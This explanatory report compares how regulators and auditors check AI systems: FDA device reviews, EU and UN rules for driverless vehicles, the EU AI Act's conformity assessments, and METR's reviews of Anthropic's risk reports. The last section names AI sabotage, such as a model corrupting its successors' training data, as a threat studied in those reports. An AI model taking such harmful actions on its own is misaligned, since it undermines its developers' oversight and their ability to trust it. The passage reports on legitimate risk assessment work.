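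Most AI devices reach the market through a procedure called 510(k), in which the company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The FDA aims to decide within 90 days, but it counts only the days on which it has the file. If reviewers find a gap, they request additional information and pause the count. If the company doesn't reply within 180 days, the FDA treats the submission as withdrawn. The FDA tells its reviewers to acknowledge what the company has already supplied, explain why it falls short and why that matters to the decision, and then ask for what is missing. The NRC has similar rules for its own requests.

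Stopping the clock is fair to the reviewers, who shouldn't miss a deadline because a company is slow to run a test. It also means a "90-day" review can take nine months, so comparisons between the FDA and agencies that count every day should account for the pauses.

When no similar device exists, a new one automatically goes into class III, the FDA's strictest, whatever its risk. The company can then ask for a lower class through a procedure called De Novo. Caption Health did this for software that, like the example, estimates ejection fraction. The FDA received the request on 28 September 2022 and granted it 149 days later, although the law allows 120. The order appeared in the Federal Register three years later as *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026). The classification already applied before then, so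 Caption Health, unlike NuScale's customers, did not have to wait for publication.

The order contains "special controls", which every later device of the same type must meet. The test data must be independent of the training data and include enough cases from important groups, such as patients with other illnesses, to calculate a confidence interval for each group. The instructions must describe situations in which the software may fail. The first developer's review thus produces public, binding criteria for its competitors, who can use the cheaper 510(k) route. But the criteria set no maximum error for ejection fraction software, so the FDA has to judge each company's figure.

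### Getting updates approved in advance

TÜV Austria's follow-up audits for even small updates keep the certificate accurate, but they discourage developers from fixing known weaknesses. The FDA proposed an alternative in 2019, the predetermined change control plan, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. The developer describes future changes in its original submission and, if the FDA approves the plan, can make them without another submission.

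FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts:

1. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the developer intends to make.
2. The modification protocol explains how the developer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, with the criteria it must meet.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the developer will reduce the risks.

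The developer must also link each change in the first part to the methods in the second. A promise to "improve the model with new data" would be too vague to test. The FDA revised the guidance in August 2025, but according to the Johner Institute, the changes were minor.

Suppose the ejection fraction software works with two models of ultrasound scanner, and the company expects hospitals to buy a third. The company's plan might allow it to retrain the software on recordings from the new scanner. It would then test the software on 400 new patients and compare the estimates with those of experts. The company must show with 95 per cent confidence that the average gap is below 7 percentage points. Performance on the two older scanners must not get worse by more than 1 point.

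Say the retrained model has an average gap of 6.2 points, and the gaps have a standard deviation of 5. The upper confidence limit is then

6.2 + 1.645 × 5/√400 ≈ 6.6,

which is below 7, so the model passes this part of the test. But if only 40 of the patients are severely overweight, and the average gap and spread are the same for them, their upper limit is

6.2 + 1.645 × 5/√40 ≈ 7.5.

The company has not shown that the software is good enough for these patients. If the plan sets the same criterion for important subgroups, as it should, the company must test the software on more of these patients before it releases the update.

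Whatever the test results, the company could not use the plan to offer the software for children or to have it diagnose heart failure by itself. The FDA has approved neither change, so each would need a new submission. The order for Caption Health's type of device also requires the instructions to state that a plan exists, give a version history, and explain how users will learn about changes. Otherwise, a cardiologist who knows that the old version read slightly low may keep correcting for an error that the new version no longer makes.

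The auditor approves the test, and the developer then runs it and judges the results. This is reasonable for narrow changes with a clear test, and much better than letting the developer choose the test after seeing the results. However, the developer can repeat the test until a model passes by luck. FDA inspectors can examine the developer's records later, but nobody outside the company watches each attempt. A good plan would therefore set the number of attempts and require the developer to keep every failed result.

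### What the public record shows

The FDA publishes a summary of its decision for most devices it authorises, and researchers have used these summaries to see what evidence AI developers supply. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) examined the summaries for 692 devices. Only 3.6 per cent reported the race or ethnicity of the patients in the tests, and 81.6 per cent did not report the patients' ages. Fewer than half contained detailed performance results.

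These figures show that a hospital often can't tell from the summary whether a device has been tested on patients like its own. The FDA may still have had that information when it approved the device, since the confidential file contains much more than the summary. The special controls in Caption Health's order address the hospital's problem by requiring the instructions to describe the test patients and give results with confidence intervals. It would help if the FDA required the same of every AI device.

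Recalls provide some evidence about the FDA's reviews. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them, about 6 per cent, had been recalled, 182 times in total. The most common reason was a diagnostic or measurement error, and 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. A recall can be as minor as a software correction, so these figures don't show how many patients were injured. But a more realistic test could often have found faults that appear so soon, and most of the recalled devices had never been through a clinical trial, which the 510(k) procedure usually doesn't require.

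This kind of research is harder in Europe, because the MDR requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and class III devices. Most AI software is in neither group, so researchers have had to search for published studies instead. Van Leeuwen and colleagues (2021) found no peer-reviewed evidence for 64 of 100 AI products for radiology on the European market. When Antonissen and colleagues (2025) repeated the search with 173 products, about a third still had none. The notified bodies may have seen good unpublished evidence for those products, but the hospitals that buy them have to take this on trust.

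## Automated vehicles

The European Union approves cars before sale, as it does medical devices, but a public authority decides instead of a private notified body. An approval covers every vehicle built to the same design. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the rules for driverless vehicles. It covers vehicles that work within a predefined area, vehicles that run between two fixed points, and automated valet parking. It does not cover a private car that could drive itself anywhere.

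### Who documents and who checks

The regulation contains both sets of guidelines. Annex II lists what the vehicle must be able to do, and Annex III describes how the authority checks this. The authority can do the checks itself or use a technical service, usually a testing company.

The manufacturer's documents come in three parts. A short information document becomes part of the approval. A fuller package describes the system, its limits and its safety concept, and the authority must keep this available for ten years after production ends. The most sensitive material, including the hazard analysis, stays with the manufacturer, but the authority can inspect it there. This arrangement sensibly addresses the concern about commercial secrets that makes AI companies reluctant to share records with auditors.

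The manufacturer must show that the vehicle is free of "unreasonable risk", meaning that it poses no more overall risk than a human-driven vehicle in a similar service. Manufacturers set their own acceptance criteria, although the Commission suggests a limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the same calculation as for TÜV Austria's tests, supporting that figure with 95 per cent confidence would take about 30 million hours without a death. The regulation's original scheme allowed manufacturers to register at most 1,500 vehicles of one type a year. A fleet of that size, working ten hours a day, would need about five and a half years to accumulate those hours.

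No test before approval can establish such a low rate directly, so the authority has to combine several weaker kinds of evidence.

### From the management audit to the yearly report

The authority first audits the manufacturer's safety management system, which includes its procedures for design, testing, suppliers and incidents. A company that passes gets a certificate valid for up to three years, which it needs to get a vehicle approved. Only this audit shows how the company deals with problems. For example, an auditor could trace a fault from a test driver's report through to the repair. Passing the audit doesn't prove that a vehicle is safe, because a well-run company can still build one that brakes too late.

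Reviewing the safety case can reveal a hazard that nobody has tested for. Suppose a shuttle relies on a remote operator when it gets stuck, and its route includes a tunnel with no mobile signal. A track test would reveal this problem only if someone had already thought of it. The regulation calls for spot checks on whether the argument is "understandable and logical", whether the company has built what it describes, and whether its tests cover enough situations.

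Outsiders can find these arguments hard to follow. Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025) explain in *Toward a Harmonized Approach* that a company's own engineers often understand its safety argument because of things they know but never wrote down. The paper recommends a section that introduces outside assessors to the system and its terminology, and another describing how the company looked for weaknesses in its own reasoning. One co-author works for the testing company TÜV SÜD, so the advice partly reflects an assessor's experience.

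Track tests show whether the real vehicle, with its sensors and brakes, behaves as the documents describe. The authority can also test situations that would be too dangerous on a public road, such as a pedestrian dummy crossing in front of the vehicle or a sensor failing at speed.

On public roads, the authority can see how the vehicle responds to people whose actions aren't planned as part of a test. It checks whether the vehicle obeys local traffic rules and whether it holds up traffic by stopping too often. A vehicle that stopped in every uncertain situation might do well in collision tests but still be a nuisance, or a danger, on a busy street. However, a few days of driving are unlikely to include a rare emergency.

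Reports from vehicles in service are the only direct evidence about rare events and gradual problems such as worn sensors. The manufacturer must immediately report any collision that injures someone, and must report certain other safety problems within a month. It also sends a yearly report with rates per hour or per kilometre. The disadvantages are that the public is already exposed to the risk and that the manufacturer writes the reports.

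### A car cuts in ahead

The regulation has a formula for when a driverless vehicle must avoid hitting a car that cuts in front of it. It uses the time to collision, which is the gap between the vehicles divided by the difference in their speeds. The driverless vehicle must avoid the collision if, at the moment the other car is more than 30 centimetres into its lane, the time to collision is at least

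*v*/(2*β*) + *ρ* + *τ*/2.

Here *v* is the difference in speed and *β* is the deceleration from braking, which the Commission sets at 6 m/s² for belted passengers. The vehicle has *ρ* = 0.1 seconds to start braking and another *τ* = 0.3 seconds to reach full braking. The first term is the distance needed to lose the extra speed, *v*²/(2*β*), divided by *v*. The last term is half of *τ* because the brakes average about half strength while braking builds up.

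The regulation gives the times below, and multiplying them by the speed difference gives the gaps.

| Speed difference | Belted passengers | Standing or unbelted passengers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 0.48 s (1.3 m) | 0.74 s (2.1 m) |
| 30 km/h | 0.94 s (7.9 m) | 1.90 s (15.8 m) |
| 60 km/h | 1.64 s (27 m) | 3.63 s (61 m) |

When another vehicle cuts in, a bus with standing passengers is not required to avoid a collision in some situations where a taxi is, because braking hard enough could throw the passengers to the floor. The rule also applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before cutting in. Even with these limits, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds is demanding. At junctions, the regulation allows other traffic 1.5 seconds to react.

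Suppose a company wants approval for a driverless taxi with belted passengers. It claims that the taxi avoids every cut-in collision the formula covers. As evidence, it simulates 20,000 cut-ins with different speeds, gaps and vehicle types. It must also supply a "simulation handbook" that documents the simulator's data, assumptions and limits, and how closely its results match physical tests.

In one simulated run, a motorcycle moves into the lane 9 metres ahead of the taxi, travelling 30 km/h slower than the taxi. With the timings in the formula, the taxi needs 7.9 metres, so it avoids the motorcycle with about 1.1 metres to spare. The authority chooses this case, among others, and repeats it on a track with a soft dummy. The taxi starts braking 0.2 seconds later than in the simulation, because its cameras take longer to recognise a motorcycle than the company assumed. The gap shrinks by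 an extra 1.7 metres in that time, and the taxi hits the dummy at about 9 km/h.

This failure casts doubt on every simulated run that used the same recognition time. The company has to find the cause, correct the simulator or the taxi, and run the simulations again. The authority should then choose new cases, so that the company can't just fix the motorcycle case. If the track results had matched the simulation across varied cases, the authority would have had good reason to trust the simulator for the thousands of cases that nobody can repeat on a track. A dozen track tests can be enough to expose a bad simulator, though they are far too few to estimate a failure rate.

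The authority must carry out or witness physical tests and cannot approve a vehicle on simulations alone. It also chooses the combinations of speed, distance and target and can keep them secret until the day of the test.

The rules for valet parking are weaker on this point. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) removed the limit of 1,500 vehicles a year for this use. A parking car may drive no faster than 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions with road users and obstacles in its path, so the cut-in formula doesn't apply. The authority sets the pass marks, but the manufacturer specifies the "smallest relevant object", which is the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect. Several of the collision tests use that object. If the manufacturer specified a ten-year-old, those tests would provide no evidence about toddlers. The authority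 can require additional tests, and it should do so for car parks used by families.

### The United Nations rules

The UN rules divide the work similarly. The manufacturer runs an audited safety management system, tests the vehicle, writes a safety case and monitors its vehicles in service. The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), points out that the rules do not set a single performance threshold, which makes the auditor's judgement more important.

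The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the rules on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It put them into two international agreements. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries accept each other's approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified the member countries on 30 July, and the regulation will take effect six months later unless more than a fifth of them object. It was not yet in force in early December 2026, and the earliest likely date is the end of January 2027.

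The United States, Canada and China do not belong to the 1958 agreement, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars*. They have endorsed the parallel Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which countries must write into their own law.

The guidance for interpreting the rules will come later. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), on a website that tracks the UN's vehicle work, lists March 2027 for its possible adoption, so authorities could start assessing vehicles about two months before they have agreed instructions. The gap was longer in the EU, where the regulation dates from 2022 and the Commission's research centre published an explanation two years later, *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024). The Commission's industry department, DG GROW, says its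 guidance is meant to help member states apply the regulation consistently, without adding requirements.

Britain has found a more serious problem in UN Regulation No. 185. In a September 2026 paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), it identified requirements with no instructions for assessing them, and assessment instructions with no corresponding requirement. A manufacturer could therefore face questions about something the regulation doesn't require, while an actual requirement goes unchecked. Britain asked whether the UN should align the assessment section with the requirements, simplify it or remove it. Aligning it seems best, because countries in the 1958 agreement could otherwise have to accept approvals from authorities that check less than their own do.

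Japan has raised a different difficulty, about systems that use a single AI model for everything from interpreting the camera images to deciding how to drive. If a conventional taxi hits the motorcycle dummy, engineers can look up when it recognised the motorcycle and when it decided to brake. A single model may have no separate recognition step to examine, so the auditor has to rely more on tests of the whole vehicle.

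### Adding a road authority

In a proposed three-role version of the process, an applicant writes the safety case, an assessor checks it, and a road authority decides whether the vehicle may use particular roads.

The road authority, in the third role, adds local knowledge. An assessor can confirm that a shuttle stops for pedestrians, but the authority knows that 400 children leave the school on its route at half past three, or that roadworks will close a lane all summer. It can restrict the shuttle's hours, change its route or withdraw permission for one street without cancelling approval of the whole vehicle type. In the EU, member states already keep the right to regulate how driverless vehicles operate on their roads. The EU certificate lists only the areas for which the manufacturer has declared that the system was assessed against local traffic rules, so a separate decision about the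 route would be useful.

A city's roads department probably has nobody who can judge a braking simulation, and it should not repeat the assessor's work. But the department and the assessor may each assume that the other has checked how the vehicle and the road interact. The assessor could reduce this risk by giving the department a short list of conditions to check, such as no snow, no level crossings and a reliable mobile signal along the whole route.

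### Self-certification in the United States and the Cruise collision

American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards and can then sell them without approval from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). This self-certification goes further than the FAA's delegation to Boeing, since nobody at the carmaker acts on the regulator's behalf. NHTSA can test vehicles after they go on sale, investigate defects and order recalls. The federal standards cover equipment such as brakes and airbags, and in 2023 none required software to meet a set level of driving ability.

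This system lets companies introduce new technology quickly and spares the government the cost of reviewing every design. NHTSA is now updating its guidance on automated driving, which may include chapters on safety cases and safety management systems, but the guidance will be voluntary and the agency is taking comments until July 2027. Because NHTSA acts mainly after something has gone wrong, it depends heavily on prompt and complete reports, which it did not receive in October 2023.

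On 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull the car over, dragging her about 6 metres underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise staff met state and federal officials the next day. According to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, the staff tried to show a video of the whole event but did not mention the dragging, and a poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing it. More than 100 Cruise employees already knew about the dragging. The company's first written reports to NHTSA also left it out.

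The missing part, the dragging, was the most important for a regulator because it was caused by a fault in Cruise's software, and any car in the fleet could have done the same. Another driver had caused the first impact, and the Cruise car had very little time to avoid the second.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then recalled 950 cars to change the software. In September 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. Two months later, in a settlement with federal prosecutors, it admitted submitting a false report. The state could act within about three weeks because, like the road authority in the three-role proposal, it controlled permission to drive on its roads.

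The European checks might not have prevented the dragging. After a collision, the EU regulation requires a driverless vehicle to aim to stop and to carry out a "minimal risk manoeuvre". Cruise's car was attempting one when it pulled over. The minimum list of track tests includes pedestrians who stand, walk and cross the road, but none underneath the vehicle. A careful reviewer of the safety case might have asked how the car makes sure the space below it is clear before it moves again.

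European authorities would have had a better chance of finding the omission. Vehicles approved under the regulation must record each detected collision and each minimal risk manoeuvre, with the time and the software version. Such a record would have shown that the Cruise car started another manoeuvre after the impact. The authorities may request the data behind a manufacturer's report, and after any serious injury they should do so before the company presents its account.

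## The EU AI Act: self-assessment and notified bodies

Under the EU AI Act, most developers of high-risk AI systems will assess their own products, declare them compliant, and sell them without outside approval, as American carmakers do. They must still keep a technical file with prescribed contents for ten years in case an inspector asks for it. A smaller group will need a notified body's assessment, as most makers of medical AI already do. In July 2026 the EU postponed these rules to December 2027 and August 2028, so neither procedure has a track record yet.

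Suppose a company wants to sell museums an installation like RIOT, the film that changes with the viewer's facial expression. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists emotion recognition in workplaces and schools as a banned practice. A museum may use emotion recognition on visitors, but the system counts as high-risk.

### Who assesses which system

The Act covers two groups of high-risk systems: AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, and stand-alone systems in the eight areas of Annex III.

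| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the product's own law requires, usually a notified body, which adds the AI requirements to its normal assessment |
| Biometrics, including remote identification and emotion recognition | A notified body, unless the developer has applied harmonised standards that cover the requirements, in which case it may assess itself |
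| The other seven areas: critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections | The developer |

Harmonised standards are European technical standards that the Commission has accepted as a way of meeting the Act. The ones the film company needs do not exist yet, so for now it would have to use a notified body.

The company may choose any notified body designated for its type of system. Article 43, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, makes an exception for systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use. A public supervisory authority assesses those instead. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, adds another exception for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Commission is normally responsible for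 assessing these. It gives the work to a notified body, which the company pays, so the company cannot look for a lenient assessor.

The same amendments removed machinery, including the press camera, from these procedures. The Commission must add matching requirements to the EU's machinery rules, to apply by August 2028.

The Act explains in recital 125 why most stand-alone systems do not need outside assessment. Professional certifiers have most of their experience in product safety, and these systems pose different risks, so the legislators limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". A notified body that can judge an ultrasound device may not know how to judge whether recruitment software treats women fairly. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas later, after considering whether enough notified bodies can do the work.

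Starting with self-assessment was reasonable given the shortage of qualified auditors, but the harm can be hard to notice, which is a reason not to stop there. The police and the press find out when a driverless taxi hits someone, but a woman wrongly rejected by recruitment software usually learns only that she did not get the job. A bad self-assessment could therefore go unnoticed for years.

Under Annex VI, a developer that assesses itself checks that its quality management system complies with the Act, that its technical file shows the AI system complies too, and that its design process and monitoring plan match the file. It then signs a declaration of conformity.

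Annex VI does not explain how to carry out these checks, so it is a poor substitute for a verification guideline. Private guides provide some of this guidance. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) turns the requirements into questions, such as "Were high-quality datasets used for training, validation, and testing?" Developers are unlikely to answer no about data they have spent a long time collecting.

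### The technical file

The company writes the same file whether or not a notified body will read it. Its contents come from *Annex IV*, which the European Commission publishes online:

1. A general description, with the system's purpose, version, hardware and instructions for use.
2. How the company built it, including the reasons for its design choices, any outside models it used, the origin and labelling of the data, human oversight, cybersecurity, planned changes, and signed and dated test reports.
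3. How the system works in use, with its limits, its expected accuracy overall and for particular groups, and any foreseeable unintended effects.
4. Why the chosen performance measures suit this system.
5. The risk management system.
6. Relevant changes over the system's lifetime.
7. The harmonised standards the company applied, or how it met the requirements without them.
8. A copy of the declaration of conformity.
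9. The plan for monitoring the system after sale.

The fourth item is useful because it makes the company defend its choice of measures as well as its results. Overall accuracy might not show that the film's model confuses fear with surprise. But the Act sets no minimum for any measure. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the company has to argue what level is appropriate for a museum.

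Small and medium-sized companies may fill in a simplified form, which notified bodies have to accept.

### An assessment under Annex VII

The film company applies with its technical file and a description of its quality management system. It also declares in writing that it has not made the same application to another notified body, so it cannot ask several at once and use whichever agrees first.

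The notified body assesses the management system and then examines the file. Its powers come from *Annex VII*, also on the European Commission's site, and they increase in steps:

- It can have full access to the training, validation and test data, where relevant and as far as its work requires. This can be remote.
- It can ask the company for more evidence or more tests.
- If the company's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself.
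- It can have access to the trained model, including its parameters, but only with a reasoned request and after every other reasonable way of checking has proved insufficient.

Suppose the file gives the film's accuracy by age group, and the auditor finds very few faces of people over 70 in the data. The auditor could request or run a new test on 300 older visitors. Neither requires the model's parameters, so the last step would rarely matter for this kind of fault. It matters more for a fraud like PIP's, because an auditor would want its own copy of the certified model to compare with the one in the museum, and the Act makes that copy the hardest thing to get.

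Annex VII sets no format for the auditor's questions, no deadline for answers and no limit on review rounds. Notified bodies will have to decide these matters themselves, and they could reasonably borrow the NRC's rules for requests.

If the notified body refuses a certificate, it must give detailed reasons. If the problem is the training data, the notified body must explain specifically what was wrong with it, and the company must retrain the model before applying again. The company can use this explanation to decide which faces to add to the training data, so the auditor should use new faces for the second test.

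A certificate for a stand-alone system lasts at most four years. Before making any change that could affect the system's compliance or purpose, the company has to tell the notified body, which decides whether to add a supplement to the certificate or require a new assessment. A replacement webcam might need only a supplement, but selling the system to hospitals to detect distress in patients would almost certainly require a new assessment. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the developer described in its original file do not require a new assessment, which is similar to the FDA's change control plans. A developer that assesses itself also decides whether a change is big enough to require a new assessment.

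The notified body then carries out periodic audits, for which it may visit the company's premises and test the system again. Annex VII sets no interval for these audits and does not mention unannounced visits, although the EU made both compulsory for medical devices after the PIP scandal. An AI developer could probably prepare for an announced visit as easily as an implant maker could.

From August 2028, notified bodies for medical devices and other regulated products will get the same powers over data and models when they assess high-risk AI.

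### Harmonised standards and the new timetable

Authorities assume that a developer that follows a harmonised standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, which is called a presumption of conformity. Developers and notified bodies can then work from the same text, as American applicants and reviewers do with the *Standard Review Plan*. The Commission asks European standards organisations to write a standard, reviews the result, and cites it in the EU's Official Journal if it approves.

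According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards for high-risk AI in May 2023. The standards organisations CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By late October 2026 they had finished one harmonised standard and were still developing the rest.

The finished standard is EN 18286, on quality management systems. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules. It changes little for the film company, although the two organisations announced it in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) with the words "This standard changes everything". The company can use it to organise its management system, but EN 18286 covers Article 17 of the Act and not the requirements for the AI system itself, such as data quality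 and accuracy. The company still has no agreed way to measure those, and applying EN 18286 alone does not entitle it to assess itself.

A draft standard for auditors, prEN 18285, would supply much of what Annex VII leaves out. VDE, a German standards and testing organisation, expects it to divide an assessment into phases, list the types of evidence for each requirement, and set out the roles of the developer and the assessor. The standard would be the closest thing the Act has to a verification guideline, and developers would benefit from reading it too.

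Outsiders have struggled to follow how these standards are written. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness from the organisations that write them (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her request matters because the standards will determine what "appropriate" accuracy means in practice, which Parliament never voted on.

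The late standards were one of the main reasons for the postponement. According to National Law Review, the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products |
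| 2 August 2030 | Requirements for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Other systems already on the market before their date are exempt until their design changes significantly. If the film company sells even one installation in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model for years with no assessment. A significant redesign would end the exemption, even if it made the system more accurate. The EU wanted to spare companies from recertifying old products, but the exemption also gives them a reason not to fix known weaknesses.

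### ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 42006

While they wait for European standards, many companies seek certification against ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard published in December 2023. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, is the counterpart for the bodies that audit and certify those companies.

Under ISO/IEC 42001, the film company would set an AI policy, assess risks and effects on people, assign responsibilities, and review its own performance. The standard's annex lists 38 controls on subjects such as data quality, testing and suppliers. The company decides which controls it needs and has to justify leaving any out, as applicants in Malta did.

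ISO/IEC 42006 adds AI-specific requirements to the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. It deals mostly with who may audit and how they organise the work, including what auditors need to know about AI and how much time they should spend on an audit. The criteria for passing remain in ISO/IEC 42001. Guidance for nuclear reviewers describes in much more detail what a good answer looks like.

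Neither document sets a performance level for a product. One control in ISO/IEC 42001 requires the organisation to define how it will test its systems and by what criteria. If the film company decides that 60 per cent accuracy is enough, records its reasons and runs its tests as planned, the auditor can find that it meets this control. The auditor has then confirmed that the company sets and checks targets, but has not judged whether the film reads faces well. The certificate may also cover a single department, or systems the company no longer sells.

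An auditor would need to follow a different standard to certify the product. iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* describes a European technical report that considers how EN ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products, could apply to high-risk AI, and that identifies gaps in existing schemes. ISO/IEC 42001 is still useful preparation for the Act's rules on quality management, but it gives no presumption of conformity.

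### A self-certified emotion recognition system

Autischer and colleagues could at first only judge RIOT's original software as it stood. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, they built a replacement by reconstructing and improving the old model, then assessed it themselves with Fraunhofer's public catalogue, again only for reliability and fairness.

| | Rebuilt original | Improved model |
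|---|---|---|
| Parameters | About 1,700 | More than 300,000 |
| Accuracy | 53.9% | 68.2% |
| Confidence in its answers | 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy (higher means less certain) | 1.38 | 0.53 |

The two accuracy figures come from different sets of images, so the real improvement may be larger or smaller than 14 points.

They had missed the low confidence when they assessed the original model from its documents. The model chooses between four emotions, so a completely uncertain model would give each 25 per cent. The highest possible entropy for four options is ln 4, or about 1.386, and the original model's entropy was close to that. It often picked the right emotion while scoring all four nearly equally. They treated this as a serious fault, which may be too harsh, because the old training method rewarded the relative sizes of the scores and not realistic probabilities.

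They also found that the original data had no information on age, sex or race. They added a third set of photographs and labels for these groups, and used altered images to imitate dark rooms and head coverings. The improved model was right for 69.8 per cent of female and 66.2 per cent of male faces. Its accuracy was nearly 70 per cent for white people, 67 per cent for Asian people and 62 per cent for African Americans. Their minimum for overall accuracy was 60 per cent, and they concluded that the system passed in both areas.

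The exercise was a good way to improve the model. The catalogue's questions led the team to collect missing data and run tests they would otherwise have skipped, and that work produced much of the documentation.

It is much weaker as evidence that the system is good enough. The model was right for only 45.6 per cent of people over 70. Autischer and colleagues disclosed this but did not fix it, because they could not find more data and did not consider older people the installation's main audience, though a museum might disagree. They also called the gap of almost 8 points between racial groups acceptable without stating a limit. An outside auditor would probably have asked for the limit before seeing the result.

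The improved model is 78.7 per cent confident on average but is right 68.2 per cent of the time. If both figures cover the same predictions, the model is overconfident by about 10 points, yet the assessment counted its higher confidence as a success.

Another check would be whether photographs of the same person appear in both the training and test data, the kind of mistake TÜV Austria's auditors have found. One of the datasets contains sequences of images of the same people, and the study does not report how those images were divided. The study also did not test the finished model on visitors standing in front of a webcam in a dark gallery.

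Autischer and colleagues state that their result does not amount to compliance with the Act, because the catalogue is not a harmonised standard and they did not assess a quality management system. Emotion recognition also belongs to the only stand-alone category in which self-assessment depends on harmonised standards, so if the rules applied today, a company could not legally sell this system based on its own assessment alone.

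### What developers of the largest models report

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, but following it gives them no presumption of conformity with the Act. The Commission had not requested any harmonised standards for these models by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research.

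A developer that signs gives the EU AI Office, which is part of the Commission, two main documents. Its safety and security framework describes how it assesses risks and decides whether they are acceptable. The developer also writes a model report for each model, which explains why it considers the release safe enough and describes its tests and safeguards. The report is normally due by the time the model goes on the market. The developer generally has to update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months.

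The developer also reports serious incidents. The first report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health.

The framework must also name who is responsible for risk inside the company. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) divides this responsibility into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, and gives developers a detailed checklist. Assurance is the internal counterpart of an external audit, so the Code separates the people who manage a risk from those who check their work.

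Outside evaluators must also test a model for systemic risk, with two exceptions. The first is when the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. The second is when the developer searched early for evaluators, for instance with a public call open for 20 working days, and found nobody qualified. In that case, the developer must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

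The AI Office can question a model report, demand information and, since August 2026, impose fines. But it does not issue certificates, and developers do not need its approval to release a model.

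## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argues in published reports that certain catastrophic risks from those models are low. METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of advanced AI systems, has reviewed several of these reports with access to some of the confidential evidence behind them. The two exchange questions, findings and revised drafts, much as a reactor company and the NRC do. But no audit authority makes a decision at the end, nobody issues a certificate, and METR has said it does not claim to audit anyone.

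Anthropic's own safety policy shapes its reports, and METR judges them by a method it devised itself, so neither works from an outside guideline. METR relies mainly on donations and accepts no money from AI companies, although they give it extensive free access to their models. Notified bodies, by contrast, charge the manufacturers they assess.

### The first three reviews

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion in each of its first three reviews, but it became more critical of the evidence.

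| Published | Risk and models | METR's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | The risk is low, and the evidence is good enough to support this |
| 12 March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | The risk is very low but not negligible, and several supporting claims are weak |
| 8 May 2026 | Automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 or less capable Anthropic models | The risk is very low, but the report's evidence is inadequate to establish this |

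Sabotage here means harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. In the 2025 report, Anthropic considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model corrupting its successors' training data. Anthropic treated the exercise as practice for when its policy would require such an argument.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) followed about ten weeks of exchanges, which changed both documents. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The published version lists 3 significant and 9 minor ones, partly because Anthropic had revised its report.

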